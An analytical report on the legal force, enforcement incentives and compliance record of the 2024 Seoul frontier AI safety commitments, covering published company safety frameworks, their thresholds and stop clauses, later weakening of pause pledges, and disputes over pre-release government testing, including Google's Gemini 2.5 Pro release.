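The Seoul company commitments have no designated court to hear cases against signatories that break them. They have little legal force, though slightly more than the word "voluntary" suggests. Most of the pressure to keep them comes from people who can penalize a breach in other ways.

### Why a summit declaration is not a treaty

In practice, whether a document is a treaty depends on whether the governments meant to create rights and duties under international law, not on its title. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is "governed by international law", "whatever its particular designation". Governments could therefore make a treaty and call it a declaration.

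The leaders who agreed the Seoul Declaration had the authority to conclude treaties, because heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can do so for their countries without documents proving their authority. But a state also has to consent to be bound, typically by signing or ratifying a text meant to bind it, and governments have avoided giving that consent at the AI summits. India put the words "voluntary and non-binding" into the New Delhi Declaration, and EU officials filed the Paris statement as a non-binding instrument.

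A government can abandon a voluntary promise more easily than a treaty. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a country that wants to leave a treaty must follow rules on withdrawal, and a serious breach can entitle the other parties to suspend the treaty. A government that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration can drop every policy in it without notifying anyone.

### When a government's word is enough

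A government can, however, create a legal obligation for itself just by making a public statement. In the leading case, Australia took France to the International Court of Justice in May 1973 to stop it testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over the Pacific. France replied that the Court had no jurisdiction and refused to appear. In June the Court told France to avoid tests that dropped fallout on Australia, but France went on testing that summer and the next.

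In 1974, French officials said that the year's atmospheric nuclear tests would be the last, because France was ready to test underground. The president said so at a press conference in July, and the defence minister said in October that there would be none in 1975. Australia's attorney-general thought this fell "far short of an undertaking", but the International Court of Justice (1974) held that the statements bound France. Under its ruling, a state has a legal duty to keep a public promise, spoken or written, if it intended to bind itself, even if no other state accepts the promise or gives anything in return. The Court reasoned that France must have known other countries might rely on what its president said, and that good faith required it to keep his word. Australia had in effect obtained what it wanted, so the Court never decided whether the tests had been lawful.

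French officials had not said that they were accepting a legal obligation, but the Court inferred one. That might worry leaders who speak at summits, though the Court also said that it would interpret statements narrowly when they limit a state's freedom. The International Law Commission (2006), a UN body of legal experts, later set out the conditions in ten guiding principles. A declaration creates obligations only if its terms are "clear and specific" and it is made by someone with the power to bind the state. A government cannot then revoke it arbitrarily, although a fundamental change in circumstances may justify revoking it.

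The International Law Commission's examples suggest that judges rarely find that a state has bound itself by accident. In two cases in 1986, the International Court of Justice found no legal undertaking in the official statements it examined. In 1995 the five permanent members of the UN Security Council gave security assurances to countries without nuclear weapons. Those countries doubted that the assurances were binding, and the Commission thought, based on the wording, that they were right.

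The governments' promises from Seoul would almost certainly fail the same test. Ministers had "the ambition of developing proposals" on risk thresholds, which is neither clear nor specific. Most were not heads of government or foreign ministers, so they would also have needed authority to bind their states on this subject. A prime minister would come much closer to making a binding promise if she announced in Geneva that her government would ban models above a stated threshold from 1 January 2028, and that other countries could rely on it.

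The rule from the French case applies only to states, so it does not make the companies' commitments binding. The commission accepted that a state may address a binding declaration to "other entities", but its principles give those entities no matching power to bind themselves. The International Court of Justice hears disputes only between states, so nobody could sue OpenAI or Samsung there. A signatory owned by a government, such as Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, would not normally commit its state either, because its managers have no authority to do so. Britain and South Korea announced the company commitments but did not undertake to enforce them.

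### Misleading customers and investors

Voluntary promises carry some legal weight because companies must answer to national courts, and most countries prohibit businesses from deceiving people. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that misleads reasonable consumers about something likely to affect their choices. It has used this power to police privacy policies that companies wrote themselves. In 2011 it accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises to users, and the company agreed to an order that restricted its conduct but imposed no fine. In 2019 the FTC announced that Facebook would pay $5 billion for violating that order.

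A rule in the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive fits the Seoul commitments more closely. Under it, a business can mislead consumers by breaking a code of conduct that it has told them it follows. The commitment has to be verifiable and firm rather than aspirational, and the breach has to be likely to affect what people buy. The promise to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit is firm and easy to verify, but a promise to assess risks during training "as appropriate" is not. The effect on purchases may be the hardest condition to meet, because few people choose a chatbot based on what its developer signed in Seoul.

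Investors have a more obvious interest in the stop clause, which could keep a company's most valuable product off the market. Executives who told investors they were following their safety framework while ignoring it would risk a securities fraud claim. But courts usually distinguish statements of fact from statements of aspiration. In 2017 an American appeals court rejected a claim by Hewlett-Packard's shareholders, who had sued after the chief executive broke the company's ethics code. The court decided that publishing the code was not a factual claim that everyone was obeying it. A court might treat "we will not deploy" the same way, or as a statement of intention that was false only if the company never meant it.

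Under the law on deception, a company takes more legal risk when it describes what it has done than when it promises what it will do. A regulator can check a claim that outside experts tested a model for two weeks, but not a claim that the company takes testing seriously. A careful lawyer would recommend the vaguer claim, so the law can discourage the kind of detail that makes a safety framework useful.

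A company can also get around these laws by publicly announcing that it no longer follows the stop clause, because it is then not deceiving anyone.

### Three scales of legalisation

Commitments called "soft law" can be soft in different ways and to different degrees. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) proposed three scales for comparing international rules. Obligation is the degree to which a rule legally binds the people or states it covers. Precision is how clearly it defines what they must do. Delegation is how much authority third parties have to interpret the rule, apply it and settle disputes about it. The scales are independent, so a binding treaty or a non-binding text can be either vague or exact.

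The table's ratings of the first five arrangements come from Abbott and colleagues. The last row applies their scales to the Seoul company commitments.

| Arrangement | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Organization agreement on intellectual property | High | High | High |
| 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water | High | High | Almost none |
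| 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer | High | Low | Low |
| 1975 Helsinki Final Act on security and cooperation in Europe | Low | Moderate to high | Low |
| Group of 7 | Low | Low | Low |
| Seoul company commitments | Low | High on publishing a framework, low on what it must contain | Almost none |

The commitments score low on obligation because companies accepted them as voluntary, and deception laws only prohibit lying about them. The commitments do not legally bar a signatory from releasing a model that exceeds its risk threshold.

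The commitments vary in precision. The original signatories had a deadline for publishing their frameworks, and the stop clause is very clearly worded. But each company sets its own thresholds, so the clause could be strict for one company and almost meaningless for another.

The commitments delegate almost no authority to third parties. Each company judges its own risks and safeguards, and the outsiders it consults can only give advice. The British government keeps the list of signatories but has no mandate to rule on whether they comply.

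Overall, the commitments are somewhere between the Helsinki Final Act and the loose practices of the G7. This describes only their legal form. Abbott and colleagues deliberately kept legalisation separate from how strict a rule is and whether anyone obeys it, so that researchers could investigate whether more legalised rules produce more obedience. The distinction is useful for describing the stop clause, which is a very strict rule with hardly any legal machinery behind it.

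### The case for soft law

Kenneth Abbott and his co-author Duncan Snidal argued in a companion article that governments and companies often have good reasons to prefer softer arrangements to precise, binding rules with an independent judge. They accepted that such rules have real advantages, especially for making promises credible.

One reason to choose soft law is speed. Parties negotiate harder over the wording of a legally binding agreement because a mistake could harm them for years. The Seoul commitments were ready about six months after Bletchley, while the EU took more than three years to turn its proposed AI Act into law. Soft law also lets the parties keep more of their independence. Abbott and Snidal were thinking mainly of states, which dislike giving outsiders power over their decisions, but companies also dislike letting outsiders decide when they can launch a product.

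They also saw soft law as a way to cope with uncertainty. In 2024 nobody knew which tests would best show whether a model could help make a biological weapon. If governments had fixed the tests in a treaty, developers might have spent years running obsolete ones. A looser text let companies try different methods and learn from the results. Because it could be read in different ways, it could also bring together parties that would never have accepted identical duties. The Seoul signatories include Google, much smaller developers, and a Chinese company alongside American ones.

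Governments can strengthen a weak agreement later. The ozone convention of 1985 was legally binding but so general that it required little. Two years later, governments added the Montreal Protocol, with precise rules on the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The Helsinki Final Act never became a treaty and had no legal force, but dissidents in the Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia could still quote it, and they set up groups to publicise how their governments were breaking its human rights provisions.

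These arguments explain the promise to publish frameworks better than they explain the stop clause. Abbott and Snidal thought that hard law was most valuable where the parties are strongly tempted to cheat and cheating is hard to detect. A company that has spent billions of dollars on a model, and alone knows its test results, is in that position. Soft law may have been the only kind available in May 2024, which is a good reason to have used it, but that does not make it the right kind for the stop clause.

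### Enforcement without a court

Without a judge, enforcement depends on people who have something the company wants. The most general pressure is on its reputation. Customers may worry that a developer that ignored its safety framework will also ignore its promises about their data, and business partners may ask for tougher terms. This pressure works best when the breach is obvious and the people who care about it have alternatives. A hospital can change suppliers, but changing achieves little if every leading developer has broken similar promises. Companies can also limit the damage by persuading some customers that the broken promise was a special case. An executive might say that the framework was an early experiment, written before anyone understood the technology, and that customers' contracts are a different matter.

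Employees can be harder to satisfy. They may learn that managers have overruled a safety test months before any outsider does, and companies will not want to lose their best researchers, who are scarce. A published promise lets employees ask managers to follow the company's own policy, which is easier than defending a personal view of the risk. If that fails, they can resign or talk to journalists. However, many staff own shares that would lose value if a release were cancelled. Whistleblower laws also often protect only people who report illegal conduct, and breaking a voluntary promise is usually legal.

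Outsiders can put pressure on a company by comparing it with its competitors. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues compared 16 companies on the eight White House commitments, which the preamble to the Seoul text largely repeats. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each company had met them. The average score was 54%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, although Apple had joined only in July 2024, about a year after the first group.

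A ranking like this is useful because the company at the bottom has to explain itself and the company at the top has no reason not to publicize the result. But Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had disclosed, and most of the White House commitments did not require disclosure. A zero means that the researchers did not find sufficient evidence, so the company may still have kept the promise without saying so. Companies can therefore raise their scores just by publishing more, though that would itself be some improvement.

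Governments also have leverage as customers and hosts. A ministry that buys AI services can write a supplier's safety framework into the contract, so that a breach could cost the supplier money in court. A government can also reward cooperative companies with early policy discussions or a place at a summit. The United States has great influence because it is a large customer and home to most leading developers, but it can use that influence against safety measures too. The Trump administration, for example, pushed companies away from outside testing by asking them to withhold new models from the British institute. A smaller country may have little leverage as a customer if it needs the product more than the company needs the sale.

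Finally, companies may keep voluntary promises to avoid compulsory rules. Legislators have less reason to act if developers look responsible, but a conspicuous breach gives them a scandal to respond to and a text on which to base a law. This can be a strong motive, since a badly drafted law could cost far more than a testing programme, but it depends on companies believing that a law might come. When Vice President Vance warned in Paris against excessive regulation, he was reassuring companies that the American government would not punish a breach with legislation. State legislatures and the EU could still do so.

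### An illustrative calculation

A simple inequality shows how these pressures combine. Suppose a company cares only about money. It will keep a costly promise when

p × (R + L) > D

Here p is the chance that a breach is detected and accepted as a breach. R is what the company would lose through damage to its reputation, including lost customers and staff. L is the legal penalty, and D is what the company would gain by breaking the promise. The numbers that follow are invented and are in millions of dollars.

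Imagine that a model has crossed a threshold and the company would gain 200 by releasing it anyway. A scandal would cost it 300.

| p | R | L | Expected loss | D | Does the company keep the promise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 300 | 0 | 90 | 200 | No |
| 0.8 | 300 | 0 | 240 | 200 | Yes |
| 0.3 | 300 | 1 | 90.3 | 200 | No |
| 0.3 | 300 | 400 | 210 | 200 | Yes |

With no legal penalty, the promise holds only if p, the chance that a breach is exposed, is more than two-thirds. A fine of $1 million barely lowers that threshold. If p stays at 0.3, the fine has to exceed about $367 million for the promise to hold. Raising the chance of exposure may be easier than persuading a legislature to accept a fine of that size.

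We can split p into the chance that outsiders discover what happened, say 0.6, and the chance that they then agree it was a breach, say 0.5. Their product is the original 0.3. More precise thresholds would make it harder for the company to argue that it had done nothing wrong. If they raised the second figure to 0.9, p would be 0.54 and the expected loss 162, which is still too little to make the company keep its promise. Independent inspectors who raised only the first figure to 0.9 would bring the expected loss to 135. With both improvements, p is 0.81, the expected loss is 243, and the company keeps its promise although the law has not changed. Precise rules and inspection are each weak without the other, which may be why Wang and colleagues asked for commitments that are both specific and open to public verification.

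A promise can also weaken while its wording stays the same. The gain from release, D, grows as models become more profitable or as a rival gets closer to launching its own. If D rises from 200 to 320, even certain exposure will not deter release, because the scandal costs only 300. R can also fall, for instance if several competitors have already broken the same promise and the press has lost interest.

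Real companies don't always behave this way. Some executives would keep a promise at a loss because they believe in it, and some would break one that it paid to keep because they overestimated their chances of escaping notice. Nobody can measure R in advance, so the inequality is useful mainly for comparing promises. Publishing a safety framework might cost a company $1 million in staff time, so even a 0.3 chance of losing $300 million is ample reason to publish. The same company, facing the same critics, could publish its framework on time and later ignore the stop clause.

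### Does high compliance mean much?

In 1996 the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom raised this problem about treaties, arguing that states may comply because they mostly sign treaties that ask for little more than they would have done anyway. They were replying to scholars who had observed that states usually comply although formal punishment is rare, and had concluded that enforcement matters less than people think. Downs and his colleagues measured the "depth" of an agreement by how far it changes behaviour from what states would otherwise have done. Deeper agreements create more temptation to cheat, so they need stronger enforcement. A good record on shallow agreements therefore cannot show that deep ones would work without enforcement.

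On this view, even if every signatory had published a safety framework, that would be weak evidence that the promise changed their behaviour, because several had written one before they signed and the others could do so with little effort. The stop clause could change behaviour much more, but only when a company wants to release a model and cannot make it safe enough. Until then, a company can comply with the clause by doing nothing.

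Downs and his colleagues were criticising what political scientists call the managerial school. Its best-known members, Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, argued in 1993 that states rarely break treaties out of calculated self-interest. More often the wording is ambiguous, the government lacks the money or skill to comply, or the changes take longer than expected. Punishment does little to fix these problems, so it is better to clarify the rules, help those who are struggling, and make all parties report their progress and justify their failures to one another. Chayes and Chayes also thought that negotiating and carrying out an agreement can change what the parties want. For example, a company that hires a testing team to satisfy the Seoul commitments will have in-house experts who argue for more tests, and its next evaluation will cost less than the first.

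According to Abbott and colleagues, the managerial school emphasises centralisation but not enforcement, while its critics emphasise decentralised enforcement, which the parties have to provide themselves. Under a trade agreement, a country can respond to a broken promise by raising its own tariffs. Similar retaliation would be dangerous in frontier AI. If one developer released a model above its threshold, the most direct way for a competitor to retaliate would be to release one too, which would expose the public to two dangerous models. Customers, staff and governments would have to enforce the commitments instead.

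Both schools can explain some of the same evidence. In the study of the White House commitments, companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Downs and his colleagues might have expected this, since good security is expensive and outsiders seldom see whether it exists. A follower of Chayes and Chayes could point out that some of these companies largely do not develop models, so the promise suited them badly. Wang and colleagues recommended tailoring commitments to different kinds of company, and acknowledged that a firm might have good reasons to keep quiet about its security.

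The schools differ more clearly over what happens when a promise becomes expensive to keep. If the managerial school is right, most failures will involve vaguely worded commitments and companies with few specialists, and failures will become rarer as the rules get clearer and the companies gain experience. If its critics are right, even the richest and most expert companies will break or rewrite their promises once enough money is at stake, most readily where nobody outside the company can check.

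## Did the signatories publish the safety frameworks they promised?

Of the 20 organisations that agreed to the Seoul company commitments, ten published a finished safety framework on time, by the opening of the Paris summit on 10 February 2025. Twelve had one by the end of that year, and there is no sign of a thirteenth since. It is harder to check whether the frameworks contain what the companies promised than whether they were published, because a framework can appear on time and still leave out the thresholds or the conditions for stopping.

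### Who published, and when

The French hosts did not report on which companies met the deadline, so non-profits kept count. An early copy of METR's online index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists eleven frameworks, including a draft from xAI. That draft may have been late, since METR's March 2025 comparison of the texts, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, links to a copy dated 20 February. Nvidia is missing from the early index but appears in the March comparison, so it probably published a few weeks after the deadline. Nvidia and Magic both signed only three days before the summit, but Magic had published its policy the year before.

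Five companies published safety frameworks in February 2025, just before the deadline. By December, xAI had replaced its draft with a final version, and METR's index listed twelve frameworks.

The table gives the latest version known for each signatory. The versions for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI come from the *AI Safety Index* (2026), which collected evidence until 3 June 2026. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, is a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. The versions for the other signatories come from METR's December list, which may miss small revisions, since it omits one that Meta made in July 2025.

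| Signatory | First framework | On time? | Latest known version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Yes | Version 3.2, April 2026 |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Yes | Version 2, April 2025 |
| Google | May 2024 | Yes | Version 3.1, April 2026 |
| Magic | 2024 | Yes | No revision listed |
| Naver | 2024 | Yes | No revision listed |
| Amazon | February 2025 | Yes | No revision listed |
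| Cohere | February 2025 | Yes | No revision listed |
| G42 | February 2025 | Yes | No revision listed |
| Meta | February 2025 | Yes | Advanced AI Scaling Framework, version 2, April 2026 |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Yes | No revision listed |
| xAI | Draft in February 2025, final in August 2025 | No | August 2025 |
| Nvidia | By March 2025 | Probably a few weeks late | No revision listed |
| IBM | None, but a summary of its existing practices | No | None |
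| Samsung Electronics | None, but a framework for AI on its devices | No | None |
| 01.ai, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai | None | No | None |

### The eight without a framework

All three Chinese signatories are among the six that published no framework. Mistral, the only French signatory, is also among them, although the deadline was a summit in Paris. Stelling and colleagues name the same six in a paper that mentions events as late as February 2026. The Future of Life Institute confirmed that Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no framework in June 2026, but it did not assess the other four.

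Mistral, which the institute's index ranked last of nine companies, has partly answered its critics. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Mistral said that the index penalises open-source efforts such as its own. Anyone can download its model weights, so businesses that use the models can add whatever safety controls they need. Mistral also warned against "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else".

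This complaint about the index is reasonable, but it does not explain the missing framework. The Seoul commitments have no exception for open models, and Meta published a framework while it was releasing open models of its own. Openness arguably makes a framework more useful, because a developer cannot recall weights already downloaded. A better argument would be that the commitments do not cover Mistral's models because they are not at the frontier. Mistral did not argue this in its statement to Axios, and its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has dismissed warnings about extreme risks as "distraction tactics".

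Z.ai's failure to publish its own thresholds is more puzzling. It answered the Future of Life Institute's survey, which Mistral and xAI did not, and its chief executive signed a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. The institute's reviewers thought that Z.ai and other Chinese developers were leaving the subject to their government. Chinese rules require developers to remove unlawful content and report it to the authorities, but the institute noted that these duties are not directly tied to catastrophic risks. Z.ai has also signed the separate Chinese industry commitments.

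IBM and Samsung are harder to classify. In March 2025 METR noted in a footnote that both had published "similar documents" in response to the Seoul commitments, but its index counts neither. IBM summarised how it already governed AI but did not set out a way to manage severe risks. Samsung wrote about AI that runs on its own devices, where a frontier model is unlikely to fit. Counting both documents would bring the total to 14.

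The total could also be lower than twelve. METR counts Cohere's framework, but that document mainly covers risks to Cohere's business customers, such as malware, insecure code and illegal discrimination. Cohere said it left out nuclear and radiological risks, and the danger of models acting autonomously, because it considered the research on them immature. That may be sensible for a company that sells office software, but it means the framework barely covers the severe risks that prompted the promise.

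### The Midas Project's tracker

On 19 February 2025, nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog non-profit, announced the results of its Seoul Commitment Tracker. It had graded the 16 original signatories on their written policies and, where it had evidence, on what they had done to carry them out. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-. Six companies received an F. METR also counted six original signatories without a framework, so the two groups are probably the same.

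Nine of the 16 original signatories had a finished framework, but The Midas Project found that only six had fulfilled every component of the commitment. Meta had published on time but was among the ten that fell short, so the result depends heavily on what counts as compliance. The tracker judged the risk thresholds vague and incomplete even in the better policies, including those of OpenAI and Microsoft.

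Letter grades from a campaigning organisation are a matter of opinion, and another group might have given Meta a higher grade. The tracker has the advantage of comparing the policies with the Seoul text itself, whereas most later assessments used a different standard.

### What the SaferAI study measured

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk, produced the most detailed assessment. They scored each of the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria. For each of the 780 scores, they recorded the relevant quotations, their reasoning and a suggestion for improvement, more than 100,000 words in all.

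A criterion scores 0% if the framework does not mention it, 50% if the coverage is moderately good, and 100% if the coverage could not be improved. Firm language such as "we will pause" scores higher than vague language such as "we may consider pausing". The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups, which cover identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the company's decisions. Anthropic scored 26%, 21%, 41% and 49% on these, an average of 34%.

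That was the highest score. The table shows the overall scores alongside three elements of the Seoul commitments that METR looked for in the December 2025 edition of its comparison: thresholds, conditions for halting deployment and conditions for halting development.

| Company | SaferAI score | Capability thresholds | Conditions for halting deployment | Conditions for halting development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
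| Anthropic | 34% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 33% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| G42 | 24% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 21% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | 18% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | 18% | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI | 16% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | 16% | No | No | Yes |
| Magic | 11% | Yes | No | Yes |
| Naver | 10% | No | Yes | No |
| Cohere | 8% | No | No | No |

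Only six of the 20 signatories had published a framework with thresholds and both halves of the stop clause by the end of 2025. METR's test is fairly easy to pass, since it records whether an element is present, not how strong it is. The three companies without capability thresholds may have a defence, because the Seoul text also allows other kinds of threshold, such as an estimate of risk. That defence does not cover the missing halves of the stop clause. The six complete frameworks are at the top of the SaferAI ranking, with Amazon tied with the lowest of the six. This suggests that the scores reflect real differences between the documents.

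The median score was 18%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company would score 54% if it copied the best text on each criterion from the twelve frameworks. Unsolved problems in a young field therefore explain only part of the low scores, since companies could triple the median by adopting provisions their competitors have already published.

The gap is widest on governance, where the median score is 20% and an imaginary company that combined the best of every framework would score 75%. Companies can copy other industries, which worked out long ago how to put someone in charge of risk. On analysing risk, the imaginary company would score only 39%. There is less to copy there, because nobody has yet published a good method for deciding how much risk from a model is too much. No framework scored above 10% on looking for kinds of risk that the company had not already listed.

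Anthropic's 34% is its score against the study's criteria, not the share of its promises that it kept. The criteria come from an earlier proposal led by Siméon Campos, a co-author, and Stelling and colleagues describe them as aspirational. The Seoul text does not ask for much of what they measure, such as internal auditors, so a company could comply fully with the text and still score badly.

The scores also rate companies' documents rather than their behaviour, so a careless company with a good policy writer will look better than it is. They don't show whether a measure is well designed, either. A company could set its threshold for biological weapons far too high and still earn credit for having one. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish their reasoning, so readers can check that score, but an assessor without that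 connection would have been better.

### Can anyone tell when a model crosses a threshold?

Under Paragraph II of the Seoul commitments, it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. Companies have handled this differently, as two thresholds for biological weapons show.

OpenAI's framework has a clear threshold. A model reaches the highest level if, when connected to laboratory equipment, it can "complete the full engineering and/or synthesis cycle" of a biological threat "without human intervention". A tester could give the model control of an automated laboratory, ask it to make a harmless substitute for the dangerous organism, and see whether anyone had to step in. Two testers watching the same experiment would probably agree on the result.

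Google DeepMind's threshold is much vaguer. In version 3.0 of its framework, a model reaches the threshold if it gives "low to medium resourced actors uplift in reference scenarios" that leads to additional expected harm "at severe scale". To apply this, a tester would need to know which scenarios Google means, how to estimate the expected harm, and how much harm is severe. Google may have precise answers internally. But the Future of Life Institute found that even version 3.1, from April 2026, does not describe severe harm in detail, so an outsider could not show that Google had applied the threshold wrongly.

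OpenAI's clear threshold is also very distant. A model could help a great many people make biological weapons long before it could run a laboratory alone. For that earlier danger, OpenAI has a lower but vaguer threshold, which its models are most likely to reach first. A model reaches it by giving novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI specifies who is being helped and the basis for comparison, but not how much help is meaningful.

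The Future of Life Institute compared the wording of five companies' thresholds in more detail. A panel of seven outside experts also graded the frameworks as a whole.

| Company | Harm it wants to prevent | How it judges whether a model has crossed a threshold | Grade for frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | In its compliance framework, harm on the scale of more than 50 deaths in one incident or $1 billion in damage | Mostly descriptions of what a model can do, with some numbers for automated research | B- |
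| OpenAI | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Mostly descriptions, with no clear link to particular tests | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | "Severe harm", with no detailed definition | Descriptions, checked with early-warning tests | C |
| Meta | A list of catastrophic outcomes | Test scores for two of three cyber outcomes, but none disclosed for chemical and biological weapons | C- |
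| xAI | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage | Test scores for chemical and biological risks and for loss of control | D |

Meta's method for assessing cyberattack risk is the easiest to follow. Meta first gives a model a set of simple hacking challenges. A model that scores below a stated level counts as moderate risk or lower, and one that does better goes on to a harder set. An outsider with the same challenges could repeat the test. Meta discloses nothing comparable for chemical and biological weapons, promising only "a combination of evaluations". Secrecy might be defensible there, since a detailed test could help an attacker. In the framework, Meta also calls for more collaboration with trusted researchers, which might improve the assessments.

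xAI's low grade shows that a good threshold needs more than a number. Its biological test measures how a model handles a set of harmless and restricted questions, and anyone with the questions could score it. But xAI does not tie the result to a specific way someone might cause harm, or say which safeguards a bad result would trigger. The institute called xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding". Z.ai, which has no framework, got a D-, only one step below xAI, partly because it has a dedicated safety team.

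Most of the other thresholds depend on what a person could do with a model's help, and the best way to measure this is an experiment comparing volunteers who have the model with volunteers who do not. The institute found that none of the nine companies had run such an experiment on the flagship models it assessed. Companies mostly use question sets and expert judgement instead, which are quicker but leave more room to dispute whether a model has crossed a threshold.

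### How the texts have changed

The frameworks have become longer and in some ways better since the deadline. METR's two comparisons show that between March and December 2025, Anthropic added cyber operations to the risks it covers and Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation. Meta added loss of control in April 2026. Anthropic now provides for outside experts to review its risk reports.

Other changes went the opposite way. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list of tracked risks in 2025 and loosened its rule for releasing models. Its first framework allowed the company to deploy a model only if the model's risk score after safeguards was "medium" or below. The second allows the company to deploy a highly capable model once it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. OpenAI makes the judgement under both rules, but the first set a maximum risk score.

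The most striking case of weakening that Stelling and colleagues describe is xAI's. Its draft framework of February 2025 set specific limits on what its models could do. In July xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's limits on cyber tests, and in August it published a final framework without those limits. xAI could reply that a draft is not a promise and that it was free to choose a different method, but it was already late with the promised document and removed the limits after releasing a model that exceeded them.

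The Future of Life Institute's panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if a model became too dangerous, the change most relevant to the Seoul commitments. Some now make pausing depend on what competitors do. One reviewer thought that Anthropic's retreat from its pledge had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

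As Axios pointed out, the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on catastrophic risk, and several members of its panel share its concerns. A less worried panel might have given higher grades and treated the new conditions as a realistic response to competition. But the conditions are in the companies' own texts, and some are older than the institute's criticism suggests. In the framework it published the week before the Paris summit, Google already warned that its adoption of the measures "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols".

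The stop clause the companies accepted in Seoul makes no exception for what competitors do. A company that adds one to its framework therefore promises less than it had agreed to, even if it published the framework on time. All four companies are among the six whose frameworks had thresholds and both halves of the stop clause at the end of 2025. The institute did not assess the other two, G42 and Microsoft.

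## Have companies kept their promises when it was costly?

Delaying a model hurts a company far more than publishing a safety framework does, because a competitor may release its own model first. Since 2023, several companies have faced a choice between moving quickly and keeping a promise, and one of them, Anthropic, rewrote its promise before it had to choose.

### Testing before release

The oldest dispute is over whether companies agreed at Bletchley to let the British institute test their models before release. After the summit, the UK government presented its agreement on testing as a move away from leaving safety solely to the companies. Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the summit, later told MPs that nine developers had agreed to "pre-deployment testing of those models for the most extreme risks", according to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology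 Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024).

The chair's statement published by the UK Government contains no such promise. Governments accepted a role in ensuring that outsiders evaluate frontier models "developed within their countries", working with other governments as appropriate. Under that wording, the US government had the main role in ensuring that someone tested the models of Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI.

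On 17 April 2024 Greg Clark, who chaired the committee, asked Michelle Donelan in the Commons whether the institute had received the new models "as was agreed at Bletchley Park". Donelan replied that the institute was testing models before and after deployment, in line with the agreement (Hansard, *Oral Answers to Questions*, 2024). She would not name the models because the information was commercially sensitive. Clark also asked whether developers had changed their models at the institute's request, and she said only that the government expected them to act on any risks found.

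Two days later Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had allowed a model, Gemini, to be tested before release, and that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had yet to do so. Donelan and Politico could both have been right, since access to one company's model would have made her answer true.

In its report, the committee called the story a major concern "if accurate" and asked the government to say which models the institute had tested, which it had failed to obtain, and whether any developer had refused to make a change. The press release, *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, was less cautious and described a refusal of access as a breach of the Bletchley agreement. The report's caution was better justified, because without an agreed text nobody can show that Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI broke a promise, only that the British government expected more than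 it had received.

None of the three could have broken the Seoul commitments in April 2024, because the commitments did not yet exist. The Seoul text would not have helped the institute much anyway. In AGORA's copy, paragraph I suggests evaluation by independent evaluators, home governments, and "other bodies their governments deem appropriate". Since the UK is home to none of the signatories, a company could follow this suggestion by showing its models only to American officials, or only to a private evaluator. So the written promises Britain helped obtain in May did not include the access it believed it had obtained in November. British officials may have asked for it and failed, or they may have thought private arrangements would work better.

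Private arrangements did improve. Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, described OpenAI and Anthropic as building closer relationships with testing bodies even as the industry became warier of public pledges. In 2026 the British institute tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). In September of that year, the Trump administration asked companies to withhold new models from the institute. A company that complied could have cited the Seoul text, which gives a special place to home governments but not to British testers.

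### Gemini 2.5 Pro

The case against Google is better documented. On 25 March 2025, six weeks after the Paris summit, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, saying it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". It did not publish a model card, the document in which a developer reports a model's capabilities, limits and safety tests. The dates in the table come from TIME; Nolan and Kahn (2025), *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*; Nolan (2025), *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*; and a timeline in PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*.

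| Date in 2025 | What Google did or said |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Released the model as "experimental", with no report on safety tests |
| 2 April | Told Fortune that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming" |
| 3 April | Told TechCrunch that there was no report because the release was experimental |
| 9 April | Had still not answered Fortune's questions about testing by the British or American institute |
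| 16 April | Published a short model card that did not mention outside testers |
| 28 April | Added a 17-page document with test results, which mentioned outside testers but did not name them |
| Late June | Published a longer technical report |
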